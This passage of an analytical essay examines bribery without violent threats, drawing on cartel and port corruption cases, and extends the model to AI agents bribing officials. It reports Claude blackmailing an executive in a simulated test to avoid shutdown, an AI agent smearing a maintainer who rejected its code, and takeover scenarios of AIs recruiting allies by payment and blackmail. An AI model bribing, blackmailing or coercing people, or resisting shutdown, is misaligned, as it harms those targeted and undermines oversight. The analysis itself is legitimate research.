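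The missing experiment would not be hard to run with small sums. Researchers could ask one group of participants for the lowest bribe they would accept for a favour that harms a third person, and ask a second group the same question while threatening to deduct 5 euros from anyone who refuses. If the 2006 model is right, the second group's minimum should be 5 euros lower. If threats cause resentment, the difference should be smaller or even reversed.

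Researchers could still infer little about gunmen from the result. The Bonn students who lost everything in the bribery game lost an afternoon's earnings, about 17 euros on average. The worst retaliation in Hyderabad cost a citizen about three dollars. Armantier and Boly acknowledge that real corruption can lead to prison, physical harm and death, which no laboratory can reproduce. Researchers also can't simply scale up the results, because a loss of 17 euros, unlike a death, can be made up. Participants face no threats to their children and know that the experimenters will not let anyone come to harm.

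Most participants are students, who have never held the power that a briber wants to use. Armantier and Boly note that tolerance of corruption may differ between groups, and cite a comparison of students and public servants in Indonesia. Judges and police officers also chose their work knowing something of its dangers, so those who stay may be braver than the average student, or already on good terms with the people who make the threats.

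Larger stakes would probably make a threat more effective, since resentment matters less when refusing could be fatal. But some people would still refuse, as the Colombian mayors who defied the FARC in 2002 did.

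## Case records: officials bought with money and no open threat

The students in the bribery games knew that nobody would hurt them. In some real cases, the people who bribed officials also made no open threat. Investigators in Colombia, on the United States border and in the ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam have learned some of the amounts paid, but they know much less about what the officials feared.

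### What the Cali cartel bought

The Cali traffickers' remark that they bought judges instead of killing them largely matched their conduct towards officials. In September 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that they relied more on payoffs than on terrorism to win local officials' cooperation. Law enforcement officials told the newspaper that a full crackdown around Cali was difficult because many local police and military commanders were corrupt. The bribes also hampered honest police, since the few in Cali did not know which colleagues to trust, according to one official from Bogotá.

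The protection was incomplete, and judges reopened a case against Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, one of the cartel's leaders, in the weeks before the article appeared. Another judge can take up a case that a bribe has settled, so a group that relies on bribing judges has to continue paying bribes.

In 1995 police raided an apartment where Gilberto's brother Miguel had been hiding and found a list of 2,800 names. The Moscow Times treated the list as a payroll and reported that it included judges, members of congress, mayors, governors, soldiers, police, journalists and athletes. But some of the names may belong to people Miguel only hoped to bribe, or to athletes he sponsored, so probably not all 2,800 did the cartel favours.

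The cartel did use violence against its rivals. Its leaders sent a team of six to kill Pablo Escobar, and all six died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The man who took down Cali*. The Medellín cartel hit back by dynamiting 47 shops in the Rodríguez Orejuelas' drugstore chain, according to a police tally in the Los Angeles Times' *Unlike Their Medellin Brethren, They Shun Open Violence*. A judge offered a bribe in Cali would have known that the cartel was fighting a war.

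The Cali cartel may also have profited from Escobar's threats. Rubio (2016) notes frequent allegations that it bribed delegates to the 1991 assembly that banned extradition. Nobody has shown that these bribes changed the result. If the allegations are true, delegates took Cali's money while Escobar's cartel was known for killing supporters of extradition. In Dal Bó and colleagues' 2006 model, it makes no difference to the official who would carry out the punishment, so a delegate who feared Escobar would have sold the vote to Cali for less.

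### Ten million dollars for a presidential campaign

The cartel's largest known payment went to a presidential campaign. *Cali Cartel gave $10M to Samper's presidential campaign* (Alsema, 2013) reports that William Rodríguez, Miguel's son, told prosecutors in 2013 that the cartel had given 10 million dollars to Ernesto Samper's successful 1994 campaign. Recordings of the cartel's leaders discussing contributions had already become public within days of the 1994 vote, and the campaign's treasurer had confessed to prosecutors in 1995. Samper denied knowing about the money, and the lower house of Congress cleared him in 1996.

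If the cartel hoped its money would buy Samper's protection, it didn't work. Police arrested both Rodríguez Orejuela brothers between June and August 1995, during his first year in office, and Colombia later extradited them to the United States. The campaign may have promised nothing, so the arrests don't prove that anyone broke a bargain. But they do illustrate the weakness of bribes without threats that the exam graders in Ouagadougou also showed. Someone who has been paid can still refuse the favour, and the payer has no remedy.

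### Smugglers and United States border officers

Smugglers on the United States border want an officer to let a particular vehicle through. In *Law enforcement corruption along the U.S. borders*, Jancsics studied 156 criminal cases from 2004 to 2015 against employees of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs the official crossings and patrols the land between them. The officer had helped to smuggle drugs in 59 cases and people in 53. The other 44 involved offences such as theft or searching a government database for acquaintances.

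In most drug cases the officer only had to skip a duty, such as an inspection. Smuggling people took more work, because passengers are hard to hide. Customs officers entered false identities in the records, and some patrol agents drove a few minutes ahead of the smugglers to warn them about checkpoints.

Several organisations have counted corruption cases at CBP.

| Count | Period | People | Average per year |
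|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | Fiscal years 2005–2012 | 144 arrested or indicted, of whom 125 convicted | 18 |
| CBP's own data | October 2004 – October 2015 | Nearly 180 arrested, charged or convicted | 16 |
| Project on Government Oversight | October 2004 – March 2018 | 210 arrested, some later cleared | 16 |
| Jancsics | October 2004 – October 2015 | 156 convicted | 14 |

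The first count comes from *Border Security*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office; the second from The Texas Tribune (2016); and the third from *Newly Obtained Records* by POGO, a watchdog group. The counts overlap and use different definitions, but each comes to 14 to 18 people a year. CBP had about 44,000 law enforcement officers, so the authorities caught roughly one in 2,500 each year.

The true number is certainly higher. James Tomsheck, who ran CBP's internal affairs division from 2006 to 2014, said that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, tried to hide corruption and limit the number of arrests, according to InSight Crime. Tomsheck was criticising the department he had worked for, but Jancsics reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that both sides hide a bribe. Nobody knows how many corrupt officers there are or whether the ones in court are typical.

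The Texas Tribune's *Cracks in the Wall* found that most of the cases involved favours for money. One officer, named George, received about 13,000 dollars for a vehicle carrying more than 200 pounds of drugs, according to ICE, the American agency that investigates customs crime. Jancsics told NBC Los Angeles about another officer who received 5 million dollars within five years. He also cites an estimate that all bribes to Homeland Security employees over ten years came to nearly 15 million dollars. If both figures are right and cover the same years, one officer took about a third of the total, so the estimate probably includes only the payments that investigators could document.

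George's price is known from his own text messages. On the day he got the money, he bought a new Cadillac for an associate. Phones matter in other cases too, because drug and people smuggling usually has to be arranged in advance. Jancsics suggests forbidding officers to carry private phones on duty.

Some of the people in these cases may have been working for a cartel before they were hired, in which case the cartel did not need to recruit them or threaten existing staff. Between 2006 and 2014, about 30 applicants for jobs at CBP admitted during lie detector tests that Mexican cartels had sent them. Investigators suspected that a customs officer in El Paso had joined the agency to smuggle marijuana, and a court sentenced her to 20 years.

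None of the counts separates officers who acted only for money from officers under pressure. Jancsics sorted the cases by what was smuggled, and his list of the ways border corruption happens includes coercion, in which a crime group makes an officer dependent on it. He cites a US Senate committee, which found that cartels look for officers prone to infidelity or to drug or alcohol abuse and exploit these weaknesses. This kind of pressure depends on what the group could reveal about the officer, so it involves no killings and produces few police reports.

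### Antwerp and Rotterdam

Large amounts of cocaine enter Europe through the ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam. Traffickers hide it in containers of ordinary goods, and someone has to get it past customs checks and off the terminal. Some of the people they bribe are customs officers, but many are dockers, planners or freight agents at private companies. The model also applies to these private employees, since they control something that traffickers need.

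The best-documented price is the one paid to Gerrit G., a Rotterdam customs officer. He worked in the department that chooses containers for inspection, and he took his clients' containers out of the system. Traffickers paid him 7.5 per cent of the value of the drugs, according to DutchNews' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years* (2017). Prosecutors estimated his proceeds at 3.5 million euros, possibly much more. The Daily Herald's *Prison for corrupt Customs officer* reported that the case covered at least two containers in 2014 and 2015, which held 3,400 kilos of cocaine in total. If all 3.5 million euros came from those two containers, he earned about 1,000 euros a kilo.

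A bribe set as a percentage of the shipment's value does not fit the 2006 model, in which the size of the shipment does not affect the bribe. The percentage suggests that Gerrit G. could bargain. It may also help keep an officer to the deal without a threat, because an officer who is paid only when the cocaine arrives has a reason to make sure that it does.

In October 2026 Belgian prosecutors asked for an eight-year sentence for Steven V., a 34-year-old Antwerp freight forwarder. Crimesite's *Antwerpse expediteur bood drugsmilieu "abonnement" van ton per maand aan* (2026) describes the case. According to the prosecutors, two middlemen offered V.'s services to well-known traffickers on Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service that police had cracked. One alleged offer was a kind of subscription. For 100,000 euros a month, V. and his middleman would always have two "switch" containers ready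 at a large terminal on quay 1742, into which corrupt dockers could move the drugs.

Part of the investigation began when a company reported a container stolen in January 2021. The container later turned up at its destination 472 kilos lighter than its papers stated, so police suspected cocaine smuggling. The cracked messages then led them to the people involved. V. was still awaiting a verdict when Crimesite reported the case, but if the messages are genuine, nobody had to threaten him to get his help.

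Police went back to the same quay on 27 October 2026 and arrested several dockers and two managers. Crimesite's *Havenmedewerkers en twee leidinggevenden opgepakt in onderzoek naar cocaïnesmokkel via Antwerpen* (2026) reports that police seized cash, expensive watches and vehicles, and that the wider investigation had already intercepted more than 1.6 tonnes of cocaine.

In a new Rotterdam case like Gerrit G.'s, police arrested three customs officers in April 2026 on suspicion of taking bribes, breaking official secrecy and preparing cocaine imports. The officers worked in the department that selects containers for checks. The investigation began with a tip in December 2023, and police recorded conversations and used an undercover agent, according to Nieuws.nl's *Drie in april aangehouden douaniers op vrije voeten* (2026). In July a court released the three until their trial, and the main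 hearing was set for 24 November.

Belgium now screens port workers before traffickers reach them. In just over eighteen months, the government gave 590 workers in the Flemish ports a negative security assessment, which bars them from critical jobs. They included 55 Antwerp dockers, according to Crimesite's *Alle Belgische havenmedewerkers krijgen screening* (2026). A negative assessment doesn't prove that someone took a bribe. If the screening removes the people most likely to accept one, attacks on the remaining workers could increase, as in the earlier example where fewer officers could take a bribe.

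### What the prices suggest

| Who received the money | What the payer got | Payment | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrit G., Rotterdam customs | At least two containers kept out of checks | 7.5% of the drugs' value, about €3.5 million | Court case and prosecutors' estimate |
| Steven V. and a middleman, Antwerp | Two switch containers always available | €100,000 a month | Intercepted messages, not yet tested by a verdict |
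| George, US border officer | One vehicle with over 200 pounds of drugs | About $13,000 | His text messages |
| Unnamed US border officer | Not stated | $5 million in five years | A researcher's account of the case |
| Samper's 1994 campaign | Unclear | $10 million | Testimony of a cartel founder's son |

George earned at most 65 dollars a pound, or about 143 dollars a kilo, a small fraction of what Gerrit G. made. The drugs in George's case may have been worth less, and the figures are from different years. Gerrit G. was also one of the few people in Rotterdam who could take a container out of the inspection system. A border crossing has many officers, so a smuggler who finds one too expensive can look for another.

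The same difference may explain why these groups did not need open threats. A trafficker on trial in Bogotá faced one particular judge, and if that judge refused, nobody else could drop the charge. A smuggler who needs only one of several hundred officers can leave the unwilling ones alone. Punishing them would cost money and attract attention, and it would not help move drugs across the border. Traffickers using ports can similarly turn to another docker or terminal.

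These payments are large enough that the people who took them plausibly did so for the money alone. But the record includes only people who said yes, so it can't show how many officers turned down 13,000 dollars, or whether a threat would have changed their minds. The laboratory and field experiments, in which roughly half to two-thirds of people took a bribe with no threat attached, are better evidence of how many accept.

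### When the official wants to stop

People often describe bribery by organised crime as a trap in which money brings a person in and fear then keeps them silent and working. The model can show why a group might use money before fear.

Suppose the customs officer in the earlier example, whose cost is 100, takes a first bribe. The group can now expose the officer, who would lose 60 in pay and time in prison. The officer will accept 40 for a second favour, because refusing would also mean a loss of 60, so the group saves 60 without hiring a gunman.

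An officer who expected the threat would not have done the first favour for 100. Doing it would lead to a loss of 60 on the second favour, so the officer would have demanded 160. The group would then pay 160 and 40, or 200 for the two favours, the same as if it could not threaten anyone. A threat made after the first payment therefore saves the group money only if the officer did not expect it.

That gives traffickers a reason to start with something that looks harmless. Jancsics writes that crime groups often begin with gifts and small favours and move on to regular smuggling. He found that 56 per cent of corruption cases among officers with five years' service or less involved drugs, compared with 27 per cent among longer-serving officers. He thinks newcomers may be easily tempted by quick money, especially when all they have to do is skip a check. Inexperienced officers may also be less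 able to foresee that a second request will follow. But the figures cover only officers who were caught, and some of the newcomers may have joined in order to smuggle.

A group that reports a bribed officer loses the officer's help and creates a witness who can identify its members. For a group with a reputation for violence, hurting an officer who wants to leave is a more believable threat than exposing him. I would expect open threats at that point, but these cases contain less evidence of them than the idea that bribes trap officers would suggest.

 

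The account closest to direct testimony comes from a 37-year-old Rotterdam port planner with a good salary and a family, who helped traffickers with cocaine shipments. According to Drimble's *Corrupte havenplanner (37) is bang voor wraakacties* (2026), which carried a report from the Dutch newspaper AD, he said that crooked colleagues had sucked him into it, that he was afraid of revenge and that he had not yet seen a euro. He gains from presenting himself as a victim, and he may fear revenge for talking rather than for trying to stop. His complaint about the money is easier to believe, and it shows that an insider, too, has no remedy when the other side breaks the deal.

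The Cali cartel was willing to kill to keep people quiet. In 1995 its leaders wanted their security chief, Jorge Salcedo, to help murder the cartel's accountant, Guillermo Pallomari, before he could testify. The order led Salcedo to contact American agents instead, and he helped them find Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela. Pallomari was not a bribed official, but the officials on the payroll had reason to fear that the cartel would try to kill them too if they became witnesses.

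The risk of prison is enough to explain why bribed officials keep quiet, even if they don't fear the group, because reporting the briber means confessing. Of the American officers in drug or people smuggling cases whose sentences Jancsics could establish, 88 per cent went to prison. Gerrit G. got 14 years. Police learned of the cases described here from phones, a tip, a missing 472 kilos and former members of the cartel, and no published account credits a bribed official with coming forward first.

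The law already gives an official a strong reason to stay silent, but it also gives a reason to stop working for the group, since each new favour adds to the risk. To keep the official working, the group has to go on paying enough or make stopping dangerous. Gerrit G.'s percentage and V.'s alleged subscription are examples of paying enough.

### Reputation as an unspoken threat

A critic could object that none of these people was bribed without a threat. Someone who takes money from a cocaine trafficker knows what traffickers do to people who cross them, so a group with a violent reputation need not mention it. This objection is hard to answer for the Cali cartel, because the Los Angeles Times article that described its preference for payoffs also reported that it used intimidation and murder "silently" when required.

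The Rotterdam district court in the Netherlands reasoned similarly (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2023) in the case of a port worker who had pointed out a container and left his cordless drill beside it, so that people he said he did not know could open its inspection hatch. The court said that everyone in the port knows how cocaine gets collected, so an experienced worker must at least have accepted the chance that he was helping to import it. Such a worker probably also has some idea of how the collectors treat people who let them down.

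High prices are only weak evidence against the objection, because a threat takes little off the price where the official can bargain. In the earlier example, it cut a bribe of 200 to 187.5. An insider who can demand 7.5 per cent of a shipment could therefore still be afraid. The model depends on the harm the official expects for refusing, which can be close to zero even when the buyer is dangerous. Traffickers had little reason to hurt an American border officer who ignored a first approach, or a freight forwarder who had never offered them anything. Officers and forwarders had much more to fear once they knew names and had taken money.

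The unspoken threat is therefore probably weak when an official is recruited and stronger afterwards. If so, the first payment is the closest thing to a pure bribe in these records. Testing this would require comparing how much similar officials charge feared buyers and harmless ones.

In January 2026, the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which investigates fraud against the European Union's budget, had three people arrested in Antwerp in a customs fraud investigation, according to its *Investigation Steamboat* (2026). AML Intelligence (2026) reports that the suspects are a customs official and two managers of companies active in customs operations, and that the alleged scheme evaded more than 11.3 million euros in import duties. The allegations include neither drugs nor violence. If prosecutors prove that the managers paid the official, the sum would show what a customs official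 in Antwerp charges people they have no reason to fear.

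## What a bribe from a non-violent AI would lack

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can send messages, spend money and take other actions without a person approving each step. No published study appears to cover an AI agent that offers a customs officer money for a favour but could not, or would not, have the officer hurt for refusing. Any conclusions about such a bribe have to draw on Dal Bó and colleagues' 2006 model, evidence about human bribers, and early reports of AI agents that pay people.

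In the worked example, the favour costs the officer 100 and half of officers are corruptible. A trafficker offers 50 and threatens a loss of 50. An AI that makes no threats has to offer 100, so it has no reason to buy a favour it values at between 50 and 100, though a trafficker who valued the favour the same would buy it. The gap is narrower if a bribe costs the briber its face value, as cash does. The trafficker then breaks even on a favour worth 75, and the AI still on one worth 100.

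Without the threat, an officer whose cost is 100 will refuse a bribe of 50, so the AI gets no favour until it makes up the whole difference in money. The size of that difference depends on how many other officers are corruptible. Where 80 per cent are, the trafficker in the original example pays only 20, while the AI has to pay 100.

The threat of violence matters most for small favours and adds little when the favour is very valuable. With cash bribes and a favour worth 1,000, the AI clears 900 on each officer who accepts, and the trafficker clears 925 after paying to punish the one who refuses.

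The officer is better off with the AI than with a briber who threatens violence, because the AI's bribe fully compensates the officer for the favour. In the model, then, bribes from a harmless AI would not deter able people from public office.

### What fear does besides lowering the price

A real officer can also report the offer, which an officer in the model cannot do. An officer who turns down a harmless AI doesn't have to fear violence for reporting it, as one who turns down a trafficker does. Suppose that every officer who refuses goes to the police, and that each report costs the AI 100 in frozen accounts or lost access. The favour must then be worth 200 for the AI to break even, or 110 if only one refuser in ten reports. How much a report would really harm the AI is unknown, since its operator might switch it off or might never hear about the report.

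The state can also reward officers for reporting bribe offers. A reward of 20 raises the lowest acceptable bribe from 100 to 120, because a corruptible officer who takes the bribe gives up the reward. A trafficker could offset the reward by threatening a further loss of 20, whereas the AI could only pay more. The nearest experimental evidence is the bribery game in Hyderabad, where citizens more often paid and kept quiet once the official could retaliate.

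Bribes from a non-violent AI would silence the officers who accepted them, because reporting the AI would mean confessing, but would not silence the officers who refused.

A non-violent AI would also have a harder time keeping a bribed officer who wanted to stop. It could not make stopping dangerous, so it would have to go on paying enough to keep the officer willing.

### What would still attract the official

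Debt and greed motivate people in the same way whoever is offering the bribe. In the exam-grading experiments, many people took a bribe that came with no threat, and nothing in the experiments depended on their knowing much about the briber.

There is some evidence that people will also do dubious work for strangers on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, which opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied the 303 job posts visible there on one day that month. One offered 150 dollars for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Another offered 60 dollars an hour to pose as someone else in job interviews, and a related post drew 72 applications.

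These applicants had no office or pension to lose. It is also unclear whether an AI wrote the posts. About a third of the 303 came through channels meant for software, and a person may have been in charge of some of those too.

Reciprocity is harder to carry over to a bribe from an AI. The students who returned favours in the Bonn bribery game knew that they were playing with another student. Two experiments test how people treat AI partners, though neither involves a bribe. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Their partner was described to them as a person, a rule-based program or a language model.

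*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies the norms people apply when a language model, acting for one participant, splits 10 dollars with another, who can accept or reject the share. Taking a share of 10 dollars breaks no duty and hurts no third person, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of how a customs officer would respond to an AI's bribe. A direct test would offer people the same bribe from a human and from an AI and compare how many did the favour.

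### Whether the official would expect to be paid

The 2006 model assumes that the official believes both the bribe and the punishment will arrive. If the officer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the AI will pay, the AI has to promise 200, four times the trafficker's 50. Paying in advance shifts the risk to the AI. If half of officers kept an advance of 100 without doing the favour, as half of the bribe-takers in the basic Ouagadougou group did, each favour would also cost the AI 200 on average.

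People who look for work from AI agents have had reason to doubt that they would be paid. One of the two researchers who studied the site RentAHuman followed an Instagram page as a post asked and sent a screenshot, but was never paid. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker being hired. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days on the site. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

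RentAHuman holds payments in escrow until the work is done. This did not help the researcher, who did the task while applying, before the site had any payment to hold. A respectable company would also be unlikely to hold a bribe for an official.

A reputation for paying could help the AI, as a reputation for punishing helps the group in the 2007 model. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a marketplace meant to give agents lasting reputations. Outside such systems, an agent's reputation may not last, because an officer could not easily tell whether it was the one that had paid a colleague. For example, the busiest account that software used on RentAHuman posted 20 jobs under three names, one of them "Claude".

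Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers the opposite transaction, in which people pay AIs to cooperate. It argues that people can credibly promise small sums because an AI will know that the payments are cheap for them. The same reasoning suggests that a rich AI could credibly promise a modest bribe. But a low cost only removes a reason to cheat, and the AI would still need a reason to pay after receiving the favour, such as wanting another one.

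Cryptocurrency offers a partial way around the problem. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that release money automatically and can guarantee payment between parties who don't trust each other. They suit data and other digital goods because software can check that the goods have arrived, but it is much harder for software to confirm that an inspector deliberately ignored a violation.

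### Holding money and leaving a trail

AI agents can already hold money. Marino and Juels give the example of Terminal of Truths, an agent whose holdings of a joke cryptocurrency rose above a million dollars after it promoted the coin. On paper, that would cover more than seventy payments like the 13,000 dollars that one American border officer received for a vehicle, though selling all of it might bring in much less. Most sums are far smaller, and the median job on RentAHuman paid 25 dollars.

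AI agents have often paid through a person's card or account. In August 2026 two companies announced a payment system meant to replace these "borrowed human credentials", according to Faridi's *Payouts.com And Casper Build On-Chain Rails For AI Agent Payments* (2026). While an agent uses someone's account, investigators can trace a suspicious payment to that person. The agent usually has a company or developer behind it too, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, and prosecutors can charge people even if they can't charge software.

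Anyone can see the amount of a cryptocurrency payment and the two addresses, but the addresses are pseudonyms. Marino and Juels stress that no bank can freeze or reverse a payment. The best chance of control comes when somebody exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because many exchanges must identify their customers, although Marino and Juels warn that some people avoid these checks. In a bribery case, the official would be the one making the exchange. Any extra risk of getting caught there raises the official's cost, and the bribe rises by the same amount.

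An AI would need a courier to hand over cash, and the courier would want to be paid and could become a witness. The AI would also have to make its offers in writing or by recorded voice. Investigators in Ecuador and Antwerp built their cases on traffickers' messages, and a company that hosts an AI agent may have a complete record of what the agent sent. An agent running on somebody else's machine might leave fewer records.

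### Approaching many officials at once

A trafficker has a limited number of gunmen, but software can contact thousands of people. One RentAHuman account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, and some posts had places for 500 workers. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Sign-ups are a poor measure of completed deals, since employers had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the places on offer in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample.

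A harmless briber pays nothing when an official refuses, so in the model it could approach everyone. But approaching everyone is dangerous for the briber because officials who refuse may report the offer. The table assumes that half of officials refuse and that each refuser decides independently whether to report.

| Officials approached | Chance of at least one report if 1% of refusers report | Chance if 10% of refusers report |
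|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 41% |
| 100 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost certain |

A single report of a bribe offer may not matter much if the police can't connect it to others, but the offers are easier to connect when software sends thousands of similar messages. Mehta and Deshkumar identified automated accounts partly by their timing and repeated wording, and found that seven simple screening rules flagged 51 abusive posts with one false alarm.

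An AI could still manage without threats if many officials were able to do the favour. Suppose ten officers could each do it, five of them are corruptible, and the smallest bribe each of those five would accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200. The cheapest would accept about 33 on average, less than the 50 that the trafficker paid when he backed his bribe with a threat. Smugglers on the American border can choose among many officers, but a trafficker facing one particular judge cannot. The AI would also have to find the willing officer without alarming the others.

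### Threats without violence

A non-violent AI can still threaten people with smears and lawsuits. Both count as punishment in the 2006 model, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that attacks in the press or the courts can also reduce a politician's chances of re-election.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. According to his Shamblog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then published an article attacking him, which he calls an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. 404 Media was more cautious, referring to an "alleged AI agent" and arguing that people overhype such agents. The agent's operator later came forward. The case involved no bribe, and the attack came after the refusal, but other volunteers may now consider the risk of a similar attack before they reject an agent's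 code.

Such attacks may matter because they cost the AI so little. Suppose a smear does the customs officer only 30 of harm, compared with 50 from the trafficker's punishment, but costs the AI almost nothing. The AI can then offer 70 in cash and break even at 70, slightly below the trafficker's 75, because it spends almost nothing on punishing officers who refuse. On these figures, smears are a complete substitute for gunmen. The figure of 30 is invented, and the real harm might be close to zero if people knew that the AI was behind the attack.

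True secrets are more dangerous than invented ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude in a simulated firm where it read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to tell his wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown, but offered him no money, so it made a threat without a bribe. Anthropic reports consistent misbehaviour across simulated scenarios with 16 models from several developers. The experiment gave Claude both a motive and a secret, so it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

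A bribe creates a secret that the briber can threaten to reveal. Revealing it is risky for a trafficker, but an AI cannot go to prison and may have little to lose. The AI's threat could therefore be more believable, though like the trafficker's, it would save money only if the officer had not expected it when taking the bribe.

The official may be afraid even when the AI has made no threat. Workers on RentAHuman cannot reliably tell who employs them, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software channel. An official who gets an anonymous offer might likewise suspect a cartel. If the official sees a one in ten chance of suffering a loss of 50 for refusing, the bribe needed falls from 100 to 95. An AI that can hire people for physical tasks could also hire somebody violent, so its lack of a body would not reassure an official who distrusted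 its intentions. One job posted on RentAHuman was to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

### What writers on AI takeover say

Holden Karnofsky comes closest to describing both the bribe and the threat. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes for the sake of argument that AIs are trying to overthrow humanity, and asks how they could win. He thinks they might recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or genuine promises. Allies could receive valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and in return rent servers and buy property for the AIs. Threats might win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Karnofsky lists payments and threats as separate methods and does not discuss how using both on one person would change the price of the bribe. He calls the detailed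 scenarios speculative.

A 2026 commentary in Fortune focuses on threats. It recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar "I can blackmail you", which few people took seriously because the chatbot could not do it, and argues that AI agents now can. Marino and Juels are more concerned with money. They argue that funds would help a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people intended, pursue almost any other aim, including hiring assistants. They want developers to test agents and add safeguards before giving them access to cryptocurrency.

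The economist Henry Thompson (2025) comes nearest to treating AI as a criminal group. Thompson applies the economics of predation to a superintelligent AI that wants people's wealth, and argues that it would often not take everything. People might flee to a rival AI, or a single dominant AI might profit more by letting them keep producing. The theory is about plunder by an AI strong enough to take what it likes, so it has little bearing on an AI that has to buy a favour.

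None of these writers on takeover appears to use plata o plomo or the drug cartels as a comparison, so applying the 2006 model to AI is an inference they have not tested or endorsed.

The model does expose a difficulty in one of Karnofsky's examples, the promise that AIs will "probably" end up in charge and will then treat their allies better. The reward comes only if the takeover succeeds, so an official who gives it a one in ten chance would value a reward of 1,000 at 100. The promise also implies that those who refuse will do worse, so an official who believes the AI could win would take it as a threat, even if the AI promised never to hurt anyone.
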